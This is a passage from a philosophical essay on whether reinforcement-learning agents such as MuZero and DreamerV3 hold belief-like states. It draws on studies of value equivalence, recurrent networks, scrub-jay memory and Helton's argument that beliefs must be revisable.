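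People who write about the minds of reinforcement-learning systems have mostly asked whether the systems are agents, and seem not to have applied Sterelny's criteria for belief to particular designs. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, come fairly close, since one of their criteria for agency in AI systems is "action grounded in beliefs and desires". *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) describes a more demanding view, which it calls mainstream, that genuine thought requires abstract concepts that combine with one another. The usual theory of reinforcement learning has one component for how things are and another for what is desirable. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) questions this separation and describes a framework in which the two emerge together from the agent's goal. We need to define separation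 before we can ask whether a real system has it.

### Four questions about separation

Suppose Mara's robot has some information about the fridge door. Someone who asks whether this information is separate from the robot's rewards might mean any of these questions:

- Origin: did reward shape the information during training, or did some other signal?
- Detail: does the information preserve only the differences that have affected reward, or others too?
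- Location: does it have a component of its own, apart from rewards and values?
- Reuse: if the reward changes, can the robot use the information as it stands, or must it learn it again?

The answers can differ. A robot that explores a house only because milk earns a reward may still learn a floor plan that would help it find anything. Another robot may have a separate component for predicting images that is too coarse to distinguish milk cartons from juice cartons, so the robot would have to learn the difference before it could fetch juice.

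The minimal account requires that an informational state can stay the same while goals change. Staying the same is not enough, because the foraging robot's number for the orchard also stays at 0.9 after apples become worthless, provided nobody retrains the robot. Unlike the number, a belief about where the apples are would remain correct and usable, so the question about reuse comes closest to what the criterion is meant to test.

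The table gives answers for five kinds of system. These answers are inferences from how each system works, and experiments support only some of them.

| System | Origin | Detail | Location | Reuse under a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free agent with stored action values | Reward | Differences that affect value, plus any that engineers build in | No separate component | Must relearn its values by trial |
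| AlphaZero | Engineers wrote the rules; game results shaped the network | The whole board | Rules and position are apart from the network | Rules carry over; network must retrain |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and search results | Training requires only what helps predict these | One function gives both the next state and the reward | Doubtful, since relevant facts may be missing |
| DreamerV3 | Images, rewards and the ends of episodes | Much of what appears in the images | Separate reward predictor and critic | World model carries over; actor must retrain |
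| Model trained without reward | Observations and actions | Whatever helps predict observations | No reward component | Ready for a planner once someone supplies a reward |

Suppose engineers want AlphaZero to get a knight into a particular corner of the board instead of winning. It can still use the same rules to work out which position follows each move. But most of its simulations stop long before the end of a game and rely on the network's estimates of who will win. AlphaZero would therefore be bad at getting the knight there until it had retrained the network.

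DreamerV3 is harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as the agent. The whole system, including the process that trains the actor, can put the world model to a new use, but the actor alone can't once training has stopped. If Mara's household changes from milk to juice, the engineers can train a new reward predictor on stored images of juice, and the actor can then learn from imagined sequences to fetch juice, without the robot moving. Until then the robot keeps fetching milk, whereas a rat in an outcome devaluation test changes its behaviour at the first opportunity.

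A model trained without reward is the clearest case of information that is separate from rewards, but it is a candidate for belief only as part of an agent that has motivational states. The minimal account requires such states, and a system that only predicts has none.

### Two doors with one value

MuZero's position in the table turns on value equivalence, which requires a model to be right only about values. He and colleagues take the exact definition from work by Grimm and colleagues. It starts with a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. A model is value-equivalent over k steps if, for every policy and every function in these sets, it gives the correct expected value of

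r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k steps. The larger the sets, the fewer models qualify. As k grows without limit, the last term vanishes, and the model has only to give the right total reward for each policy. A model that manages this for every deterministic policy is certain to support the best possible plan.

A model can support flawless planning without representing obvious facts. Suppose a robot may find itself in front of a red door or a green one. Opening either door ends the task with a reward of 1, and walking away ends it with 0. Because every action earns the same reward at both doors, a model may give them the same hidden state and still be value-equivalent for all policies.

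Then Mara asks for the milk behind the green door, because the milk behind the red one has gone off. Opening the green door is now worth 1 and opening the red one 0. But a value function that receives the same hidden state for both must give them the same number, v. If the robot meets the two doors equally often, the average squared error is

½(v − 0)² + ½(v − 1)²

The best it can do is v = 0.5, with an error of 0.25. Retraining the value function can't improve on this, because the hidden states it receives no longer contain the colour. The robot has to change how it turns images into hidden states. A model that had learned to reconstruct images of the doors would probably have kept the colour, and would need only new values.

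The robot could merge the doors and still have beliefs about them. Mara may have opened two doors for years without noticing that they differ in colour, and she still believes that each of them opens. The more troubling point is that value equivalence doesn't require a hidden state to record that there is a door at all. The state could record only that a certain action now earns 1. MuZero's training restricts this somewhat, because the model has to predict rewards over several steps and for different actions, so it can't merge two situations that lead to different rewards later in those sequences. The hidden state may also keep information that no training target requires, such as the colour of a door or a clock that never affects play.

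### How well MuZero's model predicts

To test how close MuZero's model comes to value equivalence in practice, He and colleagues trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; 30 for 1 million steps on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events; and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. They saved each agent's network at several points during training.

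Their measure of error compares the total discounted reward that a sequence of actions earns with the total the model predicts for it. For example, if a sequence earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the model predicts 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the totals without discounting are 1 and 0.7, so the error is 0.3.

For the agents' own policies, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with length, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the lengths over which the models made predictions in training. So the models were not fully value-equivalent even for the behaviour that produced their training data.

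The learned models were less accurate about behaviour that the agents avoided. At each sampled state, He and colleagues took every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In another test, they used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Models were most accurate about the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies that the agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a good policy if the model predicts that it is a poor one.

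To see what MuZero's model could contribute alone, He and colleagues replaced its value estimates with random continuations inside the model. In one condition, they also removed the learned action probabilities that normally guide the search. Without those probabilities, search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search with the game's true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With them, search did slightly better than the probabilities alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but no better in Breakout.

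Free search was a severe test because it followed sequences of up to 16, 128 and 32 steps, well beyond the 10, 10 and 5 steps that the models had practised. Still, a robot that knew what its actions did could find a decent plan without being told beforehand which actions were promising. He and colleagues found that in Cart Pole the action probabilities kept the search in regions where the model was more accurate. They suspect that the model mainly helps by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, which would make it more like an extension of the value function than a source of facts.

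This is a worry for treating MuZero's hidden states as beliefs. The model's accuracy depends on what the agent tends to do, which depends on the reward. A new reward would call for different actions, where the model's errors are largest. But the experiments kept each game's reward fixed, so this claim about new rewards is an inference. People also know most about what they do most, and a commuter who has taken one route for years may have false beliefs about all the others. But more of the commuter's knowledge carries over to new routes, such as how streets connect and what a red light means. He et al. suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations might generalize better when data are scarce, but they didn't test any.

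### Networks trained only to predict value

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found that a network trained only to predict reward can store other information too. They trained recurrent networks on simulated versions of tasks that other researchers had given to mice.

In each task, an odour signals that a drink may come 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The drink always comes in the simpler version, but in the other it fails to come on 10 per cent of trials, and only the wait distinguishes those trials. An ideal observer would track the chance that no drink is coming. At the odour, that chance is 0.1. By the time half of the drinks that do come would have arrived, it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or about 0.18. By the time nine tenths would have arrived, it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 0.53. A late drink is therefore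 more surprising than an early one. The mice's dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected reward, showed this pattern, and so did the networks' prediction errors.

Hennig and colleagues compared the activity of 12 networks per task, each with 50 units, with the correct belief state in the technical sense, a set of 25 probabilities for the hidden stages of a trial. Nobody had trained the networks to calculate these probabilities. The researchers looked for the weighted sums of a network's activity that best reproduced them. On new trials, these sums accounted for 61 per cent of the variance in the simpler task and 67 per cent in the other. The networks only had to output value, which is a single number, so they had learned more about the hidden stages than they needed to output.

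The same study contains two reasons for caution. Before any training, fitted sums of the networks' activity already explained 38 and 41 per cent of the variance in the belief state, because a random network keeps traces of its recent inputs from which the sums can partly reconstruct it. Also, networks with only 2 units learned to predict value as well as larger ones did while encoding far less of the belief state, so predicting value did not require the additional information that the larger networks acquired.

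A better sign of learning was how long each network's activity took to settle after an event. A drink may come as late as 14 time steps after the odour, while the next trial can begin 10 steps after a drink. In line with these timings, an odour affected activity for longer than a drink did in every trained network. Untrained networks did not show this pattern, even though researchers could partly decode the right probabilities from their activity.

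The result has an implication for reuse that Hennig and colleagues didn't test. In these tasks, value is a weighted sum of the 25 probabilities. If the same hidden stages later led to different rewards, a network that encoded all 25 could keep its activity and learn new weights. A network with 2 units generally couldn't, because 2 numbers can't replace 25 for every possible set of rewards. Reward would have shaped both networks, but only the larger one could reuse its information when rewards changed. Neither network plans, however. Whether a drink came didn't depend on what the mouse or the network did, so the study doesn't show how an agent would use such information to choose actions.

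### A world model recovered from behaviour

Some evidence about reuse comes from agents that can already pursue many goals. Levine's book describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that cope with changes in their surroundings. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion result about agents that cope with changes of goal. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from its choices alone.

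The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see the current state and has at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes don't change over time. The agent receives a goal and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history. A goal is either a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then pulling the fridge door, or a choice between several such series.

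Two numbers describe how good the agent is. The first, n, is the largest number of sub-goals in a series. The second, δ, is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent achieves it with probability at least 0.72. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The theorem states that one can recover an estimate of P whose error is at most

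√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Longer series and lower failure rates improve the estimate. For rare events, the error can exceed the probability itself. If P is 0.01, with the same n and δ, the error could be as large as 0.015. An agent can therefore be highly competent without having learned about rare events.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the fridge door sticks and opens on only 70 per cent of pulls. The engineers ask the robot to pull it ten times, and let it bet beforehand on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times. The robot's first action shows which bet it has picked. If r is 6, the door will open more than 6 times with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent bets on more than 6. If r is 7, the door will open at most 7 times with probability 0.62, so the agent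 switches to betting on at most 7. From this switch, the engineers can tell that the door opens on between 64 and 74 per cent of pulls, although they have never watched anyone pull it. More pulls would narrow the range. An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late, so the error also depends on δ.

Richens and colleagues also prove that this fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal that its next action settles, its choices don't provide precise information about the probabilities. To pick the action most likely to open a door, it only needs to know which action is best, not whether that action works 90 per cent of the time or 20.

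Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, without any particular reward, and those trained on longer records could handle longer series of sub-goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. But the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method therefore seems fairly robust, at least in a small world that the agent can fully see. They leave open what an agent would have to learn about facts hidden from it, though most animals and robots can't see everything in their environment.

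### Recoverable information and information in use

The theorem applies to any agent that is competent enough, however it works inside. This generality makes it powerful but limits what it can show about belief. A robot could be controlled by a huge table with a separate entry for every combination of goal and history. If the entries are good, the engineers can recover from them how often the door opens. But the entries don't draw on any record about the door, and changing an entry for fetching milk would leave those for fetching eggs as they were. The robot's information is therefore as tightly coupled to its goals as information can be. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

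A defender of the theorem's relevance could reply that no such table could exist. The paper's environment has 100 state-action pairs, and a sub-goal can be any set of them, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sub-goals, or about 10³⁰. An agent of realistic size that handled them all would have to work out what to do from something more compact, and a record of what actions lead to is the obvious candidate. This seems right for an agent that general. But the proof needs competence at only a small collection of specially chosen goals, and a modest table might cover those. The evidence for shared information is the breadth of the agent's abilities relative to its size, and the theorem doesn't take size into account.

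Decoding information from a network's activity has a similar weakness. Hennig and colleagues could partly reproduce the correct probabilities from untrained networks, because they had fitted the decoder to those probabilities. The theorem also relies heavily on an algorithm outside the agent, which poses the bets and interprets the agent's choices.

A better test, suggested earlier for the record of the jamming door, is to alter the information and see what the agent does. Researchers who study the insides of networks do this by altering activity that seems to represent some fact. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to establish that an agent has a world model risks circularity, because only an agent that already has a causal model of its world would adjust sensibly to the change. Their warning applies if the researcher assumes in advance that the agent will adjust, but it has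 little force if the researcher makes the change and observes the result, since the agent might well have done something senseless.

### Acting for reasons

When Mara goes to the fridge because she believes the milk is there, she acts for a reason. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2023) holds that reinforcement-learning systems satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that use a model to search forward are capable of a further form that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

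Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) explains why reinforcement learning matters for the minimal form. In supervised learning, engineers train a system to match answers they supply. Both kinds of training meet Dretske's criteria for agency, since in both the system learns to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the effects of those outputs, so only it produces systems that exploit how their outputs change what they encounter next. By this standard, DreamerV3's world model isn't an agent, because it learns to match recorded images and rewards, though the actor trained with it is part of one.

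With forward search, a planner predicts where its actions would lead when it chooses between them. When MuZero turns towards the cellar, it does so partly because of what it predicts the cellar will lead to, and a different prediction could have sent it to the kitchen. A model-free robot turns towards the cellar only because past rewards gave that action a high value. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as a similar capacity, the ability to model what one's actions would lead to. Under that definition, model-free systems would not be agents.

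Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, take a more favorable view of model-free agents. They liken these agents to fast, automatic human thinking (System 1) and planners to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Their comparison suggests an objection to treating search as special. An experienced driver brakes for a child without imagining alternatives, and the child is surely her reason for braking. Butlin can accept this, because he claims only that searching agents can act for reasons, not that other agents can't. Unlike the model-free robot, the driver could also use the same information for another purpose a second later, such as warning her passenger.

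MuZero's good play with a single simulation already suggested that its actions may depend little on search. He et al. cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern in most of the domains it covered. If the system would have taken an action without the search, there is at best a weak case that the action was based on what the search predicted. But this concerns only how particular actions came about, and the system would still be able to act on its search's predictions.

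A more serious difficulty for belief is the content of MuZero's predictions. Its search compares values, so its closest equivalent to a reason may be that going to the cellar is worth 0.6, whereas Mara's reason is that the milk is in the cellar. In *Agency and goal-directed choice*, Liljeholm similarly argues that psychological theories of goal-directed behaviour are unsuitable as accounts of agency because they conflate contingency, or what an action leads to, with reward. Suppose two buttons each deliver food 90 per cent of the time. If one is replaced with a button that delivers an equally valuable drink just as often, the expected rewards stay the same, but someone choosing between the buttons can now influence whether she gets food or a drink. Liljeholm proposes that instrumental divergence, a measure of how much the outcomes of actions differ, is a better index of agency.

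A value-equivalent model may treat the two pairs of buttons alike. It could therefore support action for reasons in a thin sense, where the reason is always that some action brings reward, without anything resembling a belief about food or drink. The claim that search makes action for reasons possible is more convincing for a system that searches through a model that has learned to predict images than for MuZero, because the predicted result could be a carton of milk, which the agent might then value or not.

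### Whether it matters that reward shaped the information

Evolution shaped animal minds in much the same way that training shaped MuZero's hidden states, which are the way they are because they helped to predict points in a game. Animals can learn where streams are because ancestors that could do so left more offspring. This comparison is the usual reply to the objection that information which exists only because it increased reward can never be separate from motivation. Sterelny explains belief by saying that true information is a fuel for success, so if a history of selection for success ruled out belief, it would rule out Mara's belief about the milk.

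The reply also applies to learning within a lifetime. Hennig and colleagues offer their networks as a model of how animals might learn to track hidden facts from reward alone. Reinforcement-learning theories attribute an internal state to animals, people and machines, which Langdon, Song and Niv (2019) describe in *Uncovering the ‘state’* as a summary of the features relevant to future behaviour. If that is how animals represent their situation, they too ignore differences that have never mattered to them.

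This answers the objection, since a history of reward doesn't prevent a state from being a belief. But the answer doesn't help show that any particular state is a belief, because evolution also produced the ant's response to oleic acid, in which fact and instruction are inseparable.

The comparison with evolution is also inexact, because reward training shaped MuZero's knowledge more than evolution shaped Mara's. Evolution gave Mara eyes, a memory and the ability to learn about containers. But she had to look in the fridge to learn that there is milk in it, and pull the door to learn that it sticks. She would have learned both even if she had wanted something else from the fridge. Reward training gave MuZero both the general ability to interpret a screen and the specific knowledge of what each action does in this game. The current images determine only which hidden state it is in now.

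Animals also have many needs that vary in strength within a day, so they benefit from information that serves several of them. MuZero's engineers trained it with one fixed source of reward in each game, so its training did not favor keeping information that might serve a different source of reward.

Engineers could change that by training the robot on two tasks and telling it each time which one it was doing. Any milk would count as a success in the first task, but only the milk behind the green door would count in the second. A model that merged the doors would then have an average squared error of 0.25 on the second task throughout training, so the training would favour keeping the information about colour. With enough different tasks, training by reward alone might produce information that the robot could reuse for tasks it had never practised. The same algorithm might therefore have or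 lack belief-like states depending on how it was trained.

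## Sensitivity to evidence and the revision of stored information

Suppose Mara's robot has a record that the milk is in the cellar and can use it on any errand, whatever the engineers reward. Mara then moves the milk to the fridge. Every morning the robot searches the cellar, finds no milk, and leaves its record unchanged. The record is decoupled from response and from motivation, but it would be odd to call it a belief when nothing the robot finds affects it. The minimal account excludes such cases because it also requires epistemic dispositions, including a tendency to adjust stored information to evidence.

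### The criteria in full

Starzak and Newen give their criteria twice. When they ask what justifies someone in ascribing a belief to an animal, they require sufficiently complex behaviour, internal states behind it that are largely informational and combinable, and epistemic dispositions. When they conclude by defining belief, they leave out behaviour, which is the evidence for belief and no part of it, and they list structure separately:

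- The system has informational states that are sufficiently decoupled from its motivational states and, to varying degrees, combinable.
- The informational states have a minimal structure, typically with elements that represent objects, properties or substances.
- They come with minimal epistemic dispositions: sensitivity to new information, an ability to sort it when it concerns the same object or type of situation, and an ability to adjust the relevant states in the light of new evidence.

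Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs*, a press release about the paper, lists four criteria instead. An animal must have information about the world that does more than set off an automatic reaction. It must be able to combine the same information with different motives, for example to eat food or to hide it. The information must have parts that the animal can process separately, and it must be able to recombine them in new ways. The first two criteria restate the paper's requirement for decoupled, combinable states. The other two split its requirement for structure, since Starzak and Newen think structure makes new combinations possible.

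The longer list is easier to satisfy because it omits epistemic dispositions. A robot that never corrected its record of the milk could meet all four criteria if it could break the record into parts and use it flexibly. The paper's own lists are therefore the better guide.

The paper's criteria depend on one another. To sort new information, an animal usually has to recognise an object or situation it has met before, which requires states with parts that represent objects and their properties. The animal also needs enough memory to retrieve stored information and enough learning ability to add to it. Starzak and Newen illustrate this structure with Alex, Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot, who could represent an object as red, as round and as wooden.

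Structure also lets an agent revise one item of information at a time. When Mara finds the carton empty, she stops believing that there is milk in the fridge but keeps her beliefs about the eggs. If all her information about the fridge formed a single state without parts, she could not correct one item without changing the rest.

Starzak and Newen's most detailed example is a rat in a maze with eight arms. Rats can learn that if they find ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, they will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. Starzak and Newen argue that this is more than know-how, a skill at running the maze without any belief, because the rat's information has separate components for the type of food, the place and the time, and the rat can quickly reorganise them. Rats also learned to treat one maze as two independent systems of three arms each, and to ignore the remaining two arms. The argument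 is convincing for rats that behave like this. But Starzak and Newen also mention rats that find their way by rigid routines instead of landmarks, and know-how may be the right description for those animals.

Starzak and Newen treat belief as a matter of degree because its components vary in degree. A state may bear on several actions but not many, and an animal that can put information to new uses may lack the computing resources to do so widely. Epistemic dispositions vary too. Simple believers may keep their information consistent only within one context, while language users can connect beliefs about almost any subject. Even people's beliefs come with typical tendencies to act, so they call complete decoupling from action "probably a misleading ideal".

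Starzak and Newen think that everyday talk about children already allows for such differences. A three-year-old may believe that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow, and paint him a picture, without being able to define "uncle". Listeners understand the child's belief relative to what three-year-olds can do. This view is sensible, but it leaves open how responsive to evidence a believer must be. They propose to measure decoupling and combinability by how flexibly an animal behaves, but offer no comparable measure for revision.

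### Worms, peanuts and the passage of time

Western scrub-jays hide food and return for it later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used these facts to investigate what the birds remember about their hiding places.

*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) describes the procedure. A jay hid one of the two foods, worms or peanuts, waited 120 hours, hid the other in a different place, and waited 4 more hours before it could search for both. On some trials the worms had been hidden for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124, and on others the reverse. During training, the birds found that worms were still good after 4 hours but rotten after 124, while peanuts stayed good for both periods.

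Before each test, the experimenters removed all the food so the birds could not find it by smell. The jays searched mainly for worms when the worms would have been 4 hours old, and mainly for peanuts when the worms would have been 124 hours old. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, also describes a comparison group that had only found fresh worms. Those birds searched for worms after both delays, so the first group's avoidance of old worms came from experience rather than an inborn rule.

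Later experiments excluded some simpler explanations. The jays also succeeded when they had hidden both foods in the same tray, 120 hours apart, so they weren't just going by how familiar each tray was. *Why might animals remember?* describes jays that learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, which can't be explained by learning to forget about worms after a few days.

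Critics also suggested that the jays had forgotten where the worms were. With only two places to search, a bird that had forgotten the worms' location might go to the peanuts by default. The comparison group makes this less likely, since those birds could still find the worms' hiding place after 124 hours.

Worsfold and colleagues tested the idea by adding two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. They used pine nuts instead of peanuts and delays of 4 and 76 hours. Only four of their 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worm tray, which had a 1 in 256 probability of happening by chance. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the unused trays. Including four other jays that completed only the 76-hour test, three birds went first to the nuts, two to the worms and three to the unused trays. Birds that had forgotten where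 both foods were might have made similar choices.

Over the first 3 minutes of the long-delay tests, searches increased at the nut tray but not at the unused trays, which is evidence against fading memory as the explanation. But the shift between worms and nuts was not statistically significant. It became significant when Worsfold and colleagues counted only pokes, in which a jay pushes its beak straight into one spot. This was one of many comparisons, however. They conclude that their data give additional confidence in the earlier findings, but the increase is small, and for long delays the case still depends mostly on the older experiments.

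Another simple explanation is association. *Episodic memory in animals?* points out that a rat can learn to press one lever for water and another for food, so remembering what is where need not involve remembering a past event. Researchers who want to show that jays recall particular events therefore put most weight on "when". Belief requires less than recalling a particular event. Even if a jay has only learned to associate old worms with a bad taste, to guide its search it must combine that association with a memory of where it hid the worms on one occasion and how long ago that was.

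This experiment shows combination more clearly than revision, because the jay learns nothing new about its worms between hiding them and searching for them, except that time has passed. *Why might animals remember?* summarises later work by Clayton and others that gives better evidence of revision. When jays discover that some items of a food have decayed at an unexpected rate, they change their predictions about other items of the same kind. They have therefore revised stored information in response to indirect evidence.

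Jays also use their memories for more than finding a meal. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, a jay that notices rivals watching it hide food will hide the food again later. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson's *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* adds that jays store less of a food if they keep finding it rotten or stolen. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* explains that one of the standard criteria for this kind of memory is that the animal stores the information without specifying its later use. This criterion is close to decoupling from response, and a jay that uses its memory to move food as well as to eat it meets the criterion better than one that only eats it.

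### Must a believer be able to revise?

Jays show that an animal without language can adjust stored information. A separate question is whether a state could still be a belief if its owner could not adjust it.

Many philosophers hold that believers are at least strongly inclined to follow the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with research on people, who tend to keep their opinions when evidence goes against them. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, defends a weaker condition. A believer must be *able* to revise a belief in response to strong contrary evidence, using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has, even if she seldom does so. Helton's argument has two premises:

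1. Someone who believes something and has sufficiently strong, undefeated evidence against it rationally ought to revise the belief.
2. If someone rationally ought to revise a mental state, she can do so with her present mechanisms and skills.

Anyone who has such evidence against a belief can therefore revise it. If she can't, her state must be something other than a belief, such as a supposition or a pretence.

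One objection to the first premise is that people can't choose what to believe, so they can't have obligations about it. Helton replies that people can't feel remorse at will either, yet someone who has hurt a friend ought to feel it, not just act sorry.

Helton supports the second premise with a Mandarin text that contradicts a reader's belief. A fluent reader who ignores the text may be irrational, but someone who knows no Mandarin is not. This difference could be because only the fluent reader has the evidence, so Helton adds the case of a mathematician in the middle of a long proof, who has all the evidence for the conclusion but is at the limit of what she can work out. The mathematician seems to have no obligation to draw the conclusion yet.

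Sharon Ryan offered a counterexample to the idea that "ought" implies "can" for belief revision. A man is so fond of a friend that he can't stop believing in her innocence, despite overwhelming evidence that she stole from him. Surely he ought to revise his belief, though he can't. Helton answers that only a missing mechanism or skill would remove the obligation, and the man's affection is a mental state. He would revise the belief if he lost the affection, so he has the necessary mechanisms and skills.

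This distinction is difficult to apply to delusions. Suppose a man is convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife. If fear keeps the conviction in place, it may be a belief, but if an injury has destroyed whatever would have corrected it, Helton's view implies that it isn't one. The man may behave the same way in both cases. Philosophers disagree about whether clinical delusions are beliefs, and those who deny it often point out that people with delusions are not inclined to follow the evidence. Helton thinks it is more useful to ask whether they are able to, and the answer could well differ between patients.

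Helton herself describes a harder case for her position. Sheryl learns from good evidence that the local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one view, but her mind is otherwise intact. When the market moves to Sundays, her friends tell her, she sees the flyers, and she comes across the market on a Sunday. She still turns up every Friday with her shopping bags. On Helton's view, Sheryl does not believe that the market is on Fridays.

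Helton argues that the features that make Sheryl look like a believer do not guarantee belief. A man may sincerely insist that his husband is faithful while believing that he isn't. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student can draw conclusions from supposing that a triangle has four sides. To show that sincerity, action and inference aren't enough even together, Helton uses a novel in which a teenager, Carolyn, maintains that her uncle is a vampire, and acts and reasons accordingly. Carolyn also believes that he abuses her, and the vampire story helps her cope. Helton thinks it would be very odd for a belief to exist because of another belief that contradicts it, so she takes the story to be a far-reaching pretence.

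But the reasons for calling Carolyn's story a pretence don't apply to Sheryl. She has no conflicting belief about the market, and her view doesn't protect her from anything. Her view was an ordinary belief before the lesion, and the lesion didn't change how she uses it.

Helton's treatment of a parallel argument also suggests a way to resist her first premise. Some psychologists think that people automatically believe whatever comes to mind. If people ought to form beliefs on good evidence, and "ought" implies "can", this view might imply that nobody has any beliefs. Helton denies that there is a genuine norm about forming beliefs because it could have this result. Someone who finds her verdict on Sheryl unacceptable could likewise restrict the norm of revision to beliefs that a person is able to revise. Helton can fairly reply that denying belief in a few strange cases is much easier to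 accept than denying nearly all human beliefs. But her argument then depends on how one weighs Sheryl's case against a fully general norm.

It is also unclear whether a jay or a robot has rational obligations. Helton calls a norm "a measuring tape, not a whip", and we can measure a jay's memory against the evidence without assuming that the jay feels bound by the norm. But she explains rational blame partly by how much someone cares about truth, and that explanation is harder to extend to jays.

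A more modest reason for the criterion applies to any creature or machine. An informational state has the function of carrying information about how things are, and a state that nothing can correct will do this only until something relevant changes. This supports treating revisability as one feature that makes a state belief-like, without settling whether every belief must have it. On a graded account, Sheryl's view is very belief-like in most respects but not in this one. Her case also shows that we have to assess revisability separately for each piece of information, because a mind that cannot revise one piece may still be able to revise nearly all the others.

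### Three timescales in a learned planner

No single process in a learned planner corresponds to changing one's mind. The table compares three processes that change what a planner stores or estimates. How far each counts as revision is inferred from how the systems work.

| Timescale | What changes | What prompts the change | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The network's weights | Errors in its predictions about stored experience, and rewards | Until further training |
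| An episode | The recurrent state, or a hidden state computed from recent images | New observations | At most until the episode ends |
| A single decision | The estimates in the search tree | Simulated continuations | Until the agent has chosen an action |

Training responds to evidence by changing the weights when predictions are wrong, but it can be slow to reflect a change in the world. In the Dreamer-type models that Berger and colleagues trained, each update used sequences picked at random from everything the agent had collected. Suppose Mara's robot has stored 900 pulls that opened the fridge door, which then breaks and jams on the next 100. A model that fits all 1,000 pulls without distinguishing old from new will predict that the door opens 90 per cent of the time. It would take another 800 jams to bring this down to 50 per cent, whereas Mara would suspect a broken door after two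 or three. Engineers could make training favour recent experience, but the model might then lose older lessons that still hold.

Within an episode, DreamerV3 corrects its state as soon as each new image arrives, which is the closest parallel in these systems to Mara's finding the carton empty. MuZero's hidden state in an Atari game draws on only the last 32 images, so something it saw 40 images ago has no direct effect on that state. The agent may then act as though it had changed its mind, but this loss of information isn't a revision because no evidence prompted it.

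Search changes estimates without new evidence. When a simulated trip lowered the cellar's average value in the earlier example, the robot had only drawn further consequences from what its network already stored. People also revise opinions by thinking, and Starzak and Newen count keeping one's information coherent as part of having beliefs. But search can't correct the model it relies on. If MuZero's dynamics function wrongly predicts what follows from pulling the door, running more simulations won't reveal the mistake.

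### An agent with fixed weights

If engineers stop training an agent before deploying it, its weights stay fixed while its recurrent state continues to change. Such an agent might seem able to revise its beliefs about its present situation but not its beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the fridge door breaks after a robot that uses DreamerV3 has finished training. The robot predicts that a pull will open the door, sees that the door is still shut, and corrects its state. On its next visit to the fridge, it may make the same wrong prediction. In this respect it resembles Sheryl, who can walk through the market on a Sunday and still expect it on Friday.

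Helton's condition helps explain what is wrong. It requires a believer to be able to revise a belief with the mechanisms she already has, but this robot would need further training from outside, much as someone who can't read Mandarin would need lessons. The robot would fail the condition even if the door never broke. Helton allows that a believer may never meet evidence against her belief, but requires that she would revise it if she did. The robot would meet the condition if it kept training while it worked and the training process counted as part of the robot.

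The contrast between situation and world is too simple, however, because an agent can treat a rule as one more hidden fact about where it is. Suppose the engineers trained the robot in many houses. In half of them, the fridge door opened on 90 per cent of pulls, and in the other half on 30 per cent. In a new house, the robot pulls twice and the door stays shut both times. Bayes' rule compares the two possibilities:

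Good door: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

Bad door: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245

The probability that the door is bad rises from 0.5 to 0.245 ÷ 0.25, or 0.98. The probability that the next pull will open it falls from 0.6 to about 0.31. A recurrent network that had learned to approximate this calculation would revise its information about how the door works without changing its weights.

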